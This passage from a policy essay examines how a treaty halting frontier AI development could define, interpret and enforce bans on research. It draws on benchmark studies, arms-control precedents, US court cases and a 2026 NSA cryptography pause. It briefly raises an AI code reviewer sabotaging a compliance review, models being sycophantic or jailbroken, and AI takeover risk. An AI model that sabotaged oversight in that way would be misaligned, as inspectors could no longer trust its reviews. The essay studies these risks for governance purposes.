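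An exemption for safety research would have covered the 2017 work, and OpenAI could have truthfully claimed it again in 2022, since the new models also made up facts less often. Christiano argued in 2023 that the method had sped up AI only modestly and that researchers needed it before they could study harder alignment problems. He may be right, but the research controls body would have had to judge those consequences in advance.

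### What safety benchmarks measured

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace arguments about labels with a measurement. For each of 26 chat models, they combined scores on 12 general benchmarks into one capability score. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to score as less safe.

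| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
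| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. The general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other, and ETHICS tracked general capability more closely than that. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

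The figures are out of date because the models predate reasoning training. They also describe benchmarks rather than methods, so a technique might make a given model more truthful without improving anything else, even though truthfulness usually rises with capability. The study did not cover interpretability, which examines how a model works internally, because that field had no well-established benchmarks.

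Anyone drafting an exemption should still worry that applicants could choose whichever measure favours their case. Two common ways of scoring whether a language model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations of 20 and 96 per cent with accuracy itself. Ren and colleagues found that work already gets the safety label because a famous safety team produced it, a company wants good publicity or a funder likes the term. A treaty that punished other research with prison would give people a much stronger reason to use the label.

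*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) turns the measurement into a rule for a research fund, which would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability stayed below a limit. By the paper's own account, though, no standard line separates alignment from capability. In its model, the fund can tolerate more leakage into capability when AGI deployment is further off, which suggests that a halt that was working could have a looser exemption. A new method has no track record from which to measure a correlation, so the rule suits grant renewals better than first applications.

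### Why a halt needs safety research

A halt that also stopped safety research would waste much of the time it gained. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems. Meeting that condition depends on work that Article VIII does not protect.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their systems twice as quickly, safety researchers have half as long to study and learn from each generation. A halt would give them far longer with the current generation, provided they are allowed to experiment on it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) adds that a model in use creates some risk every month, through misuse or its own misbehaviour. Those risks would continue during a halt that let people keep using existing models. Safety findings reduce all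 later risks, so earlier findings are worth more.

Safety research might also help the agreement survive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the sooner a country that cheats could catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time the other would have to respond. In one worked example, cooperation is sustainable until month 18.9. Safety research that both sides match and verify extends this to month 25.5, while halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on the assumptions, but the comparison suggests that an exemption could do more harm than good if it made monitoring much more expensive.

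Critics of MIRI's draft have objected that alignment researchers also need strong models and a lot of computing power. One supporter replied that a safety team could ask the international body for more compute, and independent researchers could check whether the team needed it. The exemption would then be granted case by case, which is slower but harder to abuse.

Safety methods carry risks other than making models more capable. *Position* (2026) warns that governments could use alignment methods for censorship, but rejects a halt to alignment research because badly aligned models already hurt people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of how irresponsible or malicious people could use the technique. It also calls for research that lowers the risk of an AI takeover without giving anyone finer control over a model's behaviour.

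Under these suggestions, the treaty would exempt particular activities rather than anything with a safety purpose. Researchers could freely test existing models, monitor their use and study their internal workings. New training methods would count as controlled research even if they were meant to make models honest or obedient. Under such a rule, reinforcement learning from human feedback would have gone ahead under monitoring, and officials would have seen the 2022 results before deciding whether OpenAI could release the models. The division is imperfect, because someone who understands a model's workings may find a way to improve its training, but inspectors can observe an activity more easily than a motive.

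### Peaceful purposes in the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, defines its ban by purpose, much as the general rule on chemical weapons does. Under Article I, countries promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article does not mention research, and the convention provides no routine inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

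The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. It employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and worked on turning anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus into weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

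The purpose rule clearly prohibited the Soviet programme. But much of the equipment for making a vaccine can also be used to make a weapon, so the official explanation was plausible until somebody saw inside the facilities. An AI laboratory could disguise its purpose even more easily, because it would not have to hide equipment such as fermenters.

Purpose can be hard to judge even when a government is not trying to hide a weapons programme. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how well it would spread an agent. American officials disagreed about whether a defensive purpose made this legal. Safety researchers who train a deceptive model to practise detecting deception would face the same question.

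The phrase "of types and in quantities" is the part of Article I most worth copying, because it lets an inspector compare what a laboratory has with what its stated purpose requires. An AI agreement could likewise exempt a narrow project only if its data and computing power were of a type and quantity that the application justified. A team working on proteins could not then justify using 15 trillion tokens of web text. The rule would still have exempted the first transformers, because they used no more data than a translation project needed.

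## Who interprets the line, and whether courts and inspectors could apply it

Under a purpose rule, someone has to decide how much web text a protein project can justify. The other definitions leave similar questions open, such as whether 400 small models count as one training run. MIRI's drafters wrote a broad clause and assigned an office to interpret it, though negotiators could instead try to settle every question in the text.

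### What the research controls body would do

In the version in MIRI's report, the research controls body is a division of a larger international technical body, and every member state sends a representative. The division sorts restricted work into controlled and prohibited research and answers questions about the boundaries. It can change the categories when conditions change, or when a researcher, an organisation or a government asks. Governments must let its reviewers see any controlled research.

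Most researchers would deal with officials in their own country. Under Article IX of the book version, each government sets up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and explains the categories to them. The agency also imposes penalties and runs a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries.

The main advantage is that officials can judge one project at a time, using its actual plans, whereas a drafter has to imagine every project in advance. Tax authorities do something similar when they rule on a planned merger. The main drawback is uncertainty in the early years, because researchers can learn little from the text until the body has decided a good number of cases. Article VIII makes this worse by setting no deadline for the body's answers and giving researchers no right of appeal.

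### One proposal, from registration to report

Suppose four researchers at a university hospital want a language model that can read a patient's whole medical record, which may run to thousands of pages. Attention requires a lot of computation on long texts, so they plan to test a version that requires less. The procedure below combines MIRI's draft with measures from Scher's catalogue, and the numbers are invented.

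The team first registers a plan to train on anonymised records, use about 5 × 10^20 FLOP on eight H100s, and compare the new attention mechanism with the standard one at three model sizes. Scher suggests that software could screen such plans much faster than American ethics boards and drug regulators now review studies. Registration mainly prevents teams from doing prohibited research by accident, but it also stops them from using accident as an excuse. If a registered team turns out to have done prohibited research, either officials misclassified the plan or the team got around the process. Getting around the process is a clear violation even if the definition of prohibited research is vague.

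The national agency then has to classify the plan. Reading medical records is a narrow application, but more efficient attention would help any model that handles long texts, and Article VIII has no rule for which of these facts matters more. The agency refers the plan to the research controls body, which classes it as controlled research with conditions. The team may not train on general text and must report any reduction in compute greater than fivefold.

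The experiments take two months, and the team writes a paper reporting an average saving of 2.6. Because the research is controlled, the paper goes to the research controls body before a journal. A reviewer asks for the saving at each model size. A doctoral student makes the table and finds savings of 1.5 at 10^18 FLOP, 2.4 at 10^19 and 3.8 at 10^20. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by about 1.6. On that trend, the saving would reach 25 at 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit.

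Nobody was looking for this, no result broke the conditions, and the trend may fail at larger scales. But the student now has reason to think she has made a restricted discovery, so she reports it through the secure channel, and the body has to decide from three data points. If it reclassifies the method as prohibited, the team can publish how well the model reads records but not how it works, though four researchers and a reviewer will still know the method.

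The student loses the main chapter of her thesis and may also come under surveillance. The book version of *Article IX* lists as a possible measure monitoring the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who have worked on restricted topics. The report version omits whereabouts. If she had said nothing, the reviewer might not have noticed the trend, so the procedure relies on people reporting against their own interests. MIRI's drafters suggest using incentives as well as penalties, and point to a centre founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. A fund that paid for a replacement thesis would cost much less.

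### Pressure on the committee

A sceptic could object that none of this defines the prohibited research. The officials in the example had no better test than the drafters did, so the argument has only moved from a negotiation, which eventually ends, to a committee that laboratories can lobby indefinitely.

Laboratories would have strong reasons to lobby for looser categories, since each knows what it would gain, while the added risk is spread over everyone else. They also employ many of the people qualified to serve on the committee. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to frontier development. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974, after years of complaints that the commission put promotion ahead of regulation, Congress split the two jobs between separate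 agencies.

Genetic engineering shows how far a committee can loosen the rules it interprets. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for experiments that join DNA from different organisms. They prohibited some, such as cloning the genes for potent toxins, and set containment levels for the rest. An advisory committee interpreted the guidelines and proposed changes. By 1982 NIH had replaced the prohibitions with case-by-case review and exempted most experiments.

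That loosening was probably right, because years of experiments had produced none of the feared disasters. A committee on AI research would learn less from experience, because small experiments can mislead and the treaty would forbid the large training run needed to settle the question. NIH could also have tightened its guidelines again, but a training method can't be withdrawn once it has been published.

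Negotiators could write voting rules that account for this difference. A simple majority might be enough to tighten a category immediately, while loosening one would require a larger majority and a waiting period. The treaty could also bar committee members from working for a laboratory for some years after they leave, and require the committee to publish its reasons except where they would reveal a method. These rules would slow any drift and make it easier to see, but they would not give the committee a better test of danger.

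The committee would also feel pressure to be too strict, because people remember an official who approves a disastrous project but rarely notice one who blocks a useful one. It would probably be hard on academics and easier on the few companies that can afford to argue with it for months. But any alternative the sceptic proposes would also need officials, since even a plain compute limit has to be interpreted.

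### Categories that change after ratification

Governments would have to ratify an agreement knowing that its categories might later grow. They have accepted this before, with safeguards. Changes to the chemical weapons schedules can take about a year and give every member a chance to object. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already covered. The change then binds every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

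Under the international whaling convention, a government that objects to a new rule in time is not bound by it. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling and still hunts whales legally. Such an opt-out would ruin a research ban, because a method published in one country is available in all the others.

The Montreal model seems the best fit. The research controls body could move work between the controlled and prohibited categories for all parties at once, but adding a new subject, such as AI paradigms beyond machine learning, would require fresh ratification. Countries with leading laboratories would still worry about a body they did not control. To reassure the two largest, the United States and China, the version in MIRI's report would have them conduct the interviews and supply the resident auditors. French or Korean companies may not want American and Chinese officials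 to read their code.

In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington considered a decision by the Montreal Protocol's members about how much methyl bromide, a pesticide, countries could keep using. The court held that US judges could not enforce such later decisions as law, partly because doing so would raise doubts about giving legislative power to an international body. If members of an AI treaty changed a prohibited category, a US agency would therefore have to adopt the change itself.

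*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts would treat restrictions on AI, concludes that Congress would first have to pass a statute giving an agency this power. Mark and Scher also worry that ordinary rule-making is too slow for AI. Drug law offers a faster model. Since 1984 the attorney general has been able to add a new drug temporarily to the list of controlled substances on 30 days' notice. The Supreme Court upheld the attorney general's power in 1991, in the case of a couple convicted of making a stimulant called Euphoria.

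### Restricted Data and the hydrogen bomb

The closest precedent for a broad clause with an official interpreter is the US Atomic Energy Act, which MIRI's drafters cite. The nuclear information it covers, known as Restricted Data, is classified from the moment someone thinks of it unless officials release it, so lawyers call it "born secret". In 2001 the Department of Energy applied the category to details of a laser method for enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex Systems had developed privately.

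Besides the clear subject, several things made this workable for weapons design. In 1946 nearly everyone who knew the secrets had worked for the government and was used to its security rules. Few people outside weapons and reactor work needed the information. The underlying physics was already public, as Mark and Scher note, so the secrecy mostly covered engineering. Someone who learned a secret still needed uranium or plutonium and the factories to make it.

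AI research lacks most of these advantages. Private companies hold the most valuable methods, their staff change jobs often, and hospitals and banks use the same techniques as frontier laboratories. But AI research does need chips, much as a nuclear weapon needs scarce materials. If inspectors controlled the large clusters, a leaked training method would do less harm, just as a leaked bomb design does less harm when plutonium is guarded.

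A court examined the definition closely in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without access to classified documents, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates, and *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to print his account. The government asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin for an injunction. The court granted it and found that the statute was "not vague or overbroad" as applied to the article. Judge Robert Warren concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in the public realm.

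Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes heavy industry and a team of able scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by steering it away from some approaches that don't work. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, while wrongly allowing publication could lead to a nuclear war that nobody could undo.

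A government defending secrecy for AI research could make both arguments, but would find it harder to prove the danger. Nobody in 1979 doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas a court today would have to accept a forecast about systems that do not exist yet. Mark and Scher consider a ban on publishing AI research a "classic prior restraint", an order that stops speech before it happens. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A single paper on a better optimiser would rarely meet that test, even if a hundred such papers together might be dangerous.

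In June 1979, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin refused the magazine's motion to lift the injunction. In September, a Madison newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same information. The government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November. *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, counts the injunction among very few of its kind in American history. No higher court has decided whether the government may make a private person's own ideas secret.

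The injunction held for about six months, then failed because a second outsider had reached similar conclusions. This would probably happen more often in AI, where far more people have the skills and equipment.

### The cryptography request

In late 2026 the US government tried to hold back a field of AI research without publishing any definition. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the government.

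The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, then asked for a pause. Citing unnamed sources, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, says that Anthropic's work has been on hold since October, Google's has been at a standstill since November, and OpenAI has also paused. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) confirms the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. It describes restricting access to the findings, tightening security, keeping methods unpublished and adding safeguards to stop the companies' models from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography. It also warns that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

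Speed is a big advantage of an informal arrangement. The NSA had to persuade only a few companies, and each could ask what the agency meant, whereas the export rules on intrusion software took almost eight years to settle. An attack on cryptography is also easier to recognise than progress toward superintelligence because it has a particular target. The companies could tell the public that the weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography.

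Outsiders are worse off, because a university researcher who wants to use AI to look for weaknesses has no text to consult and nobody to appeal to. According to the Reuters report, the NSA has proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work. VandeHei compares the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the agency handled the encryption problem.

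Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. An international agreement could partly answer that objection by binding the foreign companies too. But China could not check an unwritten understanding between an American agency and three American companies, so an agreement between governments would have to be written down.

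### What a criminal law has to tell researchers

An unwritten line also cannot support a prison sentence. US courts strike down criminal laws that don't give ordinary people fair notice of what they forbid, or that leave police and prosecutors free to apply them as they like. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had been imagining a typical version of each crime and guessing how risky it was. The Court added that it did not doubt the validity of laws that apply a standard such as substantial risk to what a defendant actually did.

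Research that "would materially advance toward ASI" falls between these cases. The court would have to measure how much a real experiment contributes to a system that does not exist.

The research controls body could help a prosecutor defend the broad clause against a vagueness challenge, because researchers could ask the body what the clause means. In a 1982 case about a shop that sold drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court noted that a business may be able to clear up a vague rule by asking the authorities. But the same decision allowed less vagueness in criminal laws than in civil ones, so a right to ask might not save the clause by itself. A conviction would be more likely to survive a vagueness challenge if the prosecutor also proved that the defendant knew the work was forbidden.

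The safest charge would therefore concern a specific act, such as continuing an experiment after an order to stop. In the hospital example, a jury could easily decide whether the student's professor kept running the method after the body had prohibited it, but would find it much harder to decide whether the first experiment was a material step toward superintelligence. A duty to register could work the same way, but only if the law clearly defined who has to register.

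Vague laws can also deter too much. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier AI research would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If the boundary were unclear, some of the people who stopped would have been working on projects the treaty allowed.

### Source code as speech

In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software much like a weapon, and posting it on the internet counted as exporting it. Researchers challenged these rules in court.

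Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. In 1996 a federal district court in California held that source code, the human-readable form of a program, is speech. Later that year it held that the licensing rules for encryption software were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government moved the rules to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 the court struck down the new version too.

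In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld that ruling by two votes to one. Its reasons were that the rules applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials almost unlimited discretion, and lacked safeguards such as a firm deadline and review by a judge. The panel stressed that its decision was narrow, and it did not hold that all software is speech.

That opinion no longer has legal force, though lawyers can still cite its reasoning. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 to rehear the case with more judges. The government loosened its export rules in January 2000, the rehearing never took place, and the district court dismissed what remained of the case in 2003.

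Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar complaint. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he needed a licence to export a book chapter containing such code electronically, but not on paper. A district court ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that encryption code is mainly a tool. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

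The Sixth Circuit sent the case back for the district court to look at the new export rules, without striking them down. It held that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interests. Its holding on source code still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. In 2001 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, likewise treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did.

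These rulings suggest that the United States could restrict training runs more easily than papers. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect algorithms but probably not model weights (a trained model's parameters), and to protect academic research more strongly than commercial research. They think a licensing system for models would probably survive a First Amendment challenge if it had proper procedural safeguards. Article VIII's ban on publishing and teaching prohibited research is much more vulnerable to such a challenge. Putting the ban in a treaty would not protect it, because a treaty cannot override constitutional rights.

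In the hospital example, the review before publication is therefore the step most likely to fail in court. A short deadline, written reasons and a quick appeal to a judge would fix some of the faults the Ninth Circuit panel identified.

### What inspectors could check

The choice of definition also determines what evidence inspectors can look for. The table pairs each definition with the best-suited checks in Scher's catalogue, except in the second row, where inspectors would have to run their own experiments.

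| Definition | Main way to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden or approved techniques | Software reviews training code for forbidden or new methods | Misses code on undeclared chips |
| Gain in training efficiency | Inspectors repeat the training with the old and new methods | Expensive, and depends on scale and tuning |
| What the system can do | Independent tests of the finished model | Cannot prove that an ability is absent |
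| Compute used | Records of chip activity, such as power draw | Misses small hidden clusters |
| Purpose | Interviews, documents and resident auditors | Misses sincere teams that find a general method |

Code review is well suited to checking compliance with rules about novelty, especially if software does most of the review and keeps the code private. Inspectors would have to make sure all the relevant code reached the reviewing program and that nobody had tricked it. If the reviewer were an AI model, they would also need to know that it was not sabotaging the review.

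A compute limit needs less interpretation than a rule based on the purpose of research. Scher suggests that software could use power draw and memory traffic to classify what monitored chips are doing. Inspectors cannot tell from those signals why somebody ran an experiment, so the signals do little to help them apply a purpose rule.

Inspectors would have to judge purpose mostly by talking to people and reading their files. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. It also allows short-notice inspections that a country cannot refuse, but no government has ever requested one. MIRI's draft may be weaker here, because a surprise inspection needs the consensus of its Executive Council, and a suspected country with a seat there could presumably block it. The CIA and the NSA give their staff lie-detector tests, but scientists have not established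 that these work for screening.

Scher expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering to be the best ways of finding secret projects, and cites as a model the US programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers, like courts and inspectors, need a rule they can apply. An engineer may not know whether a new optimiser is a material step toward superintelligence, but would probably know if the company had hidden the project from the authorities.
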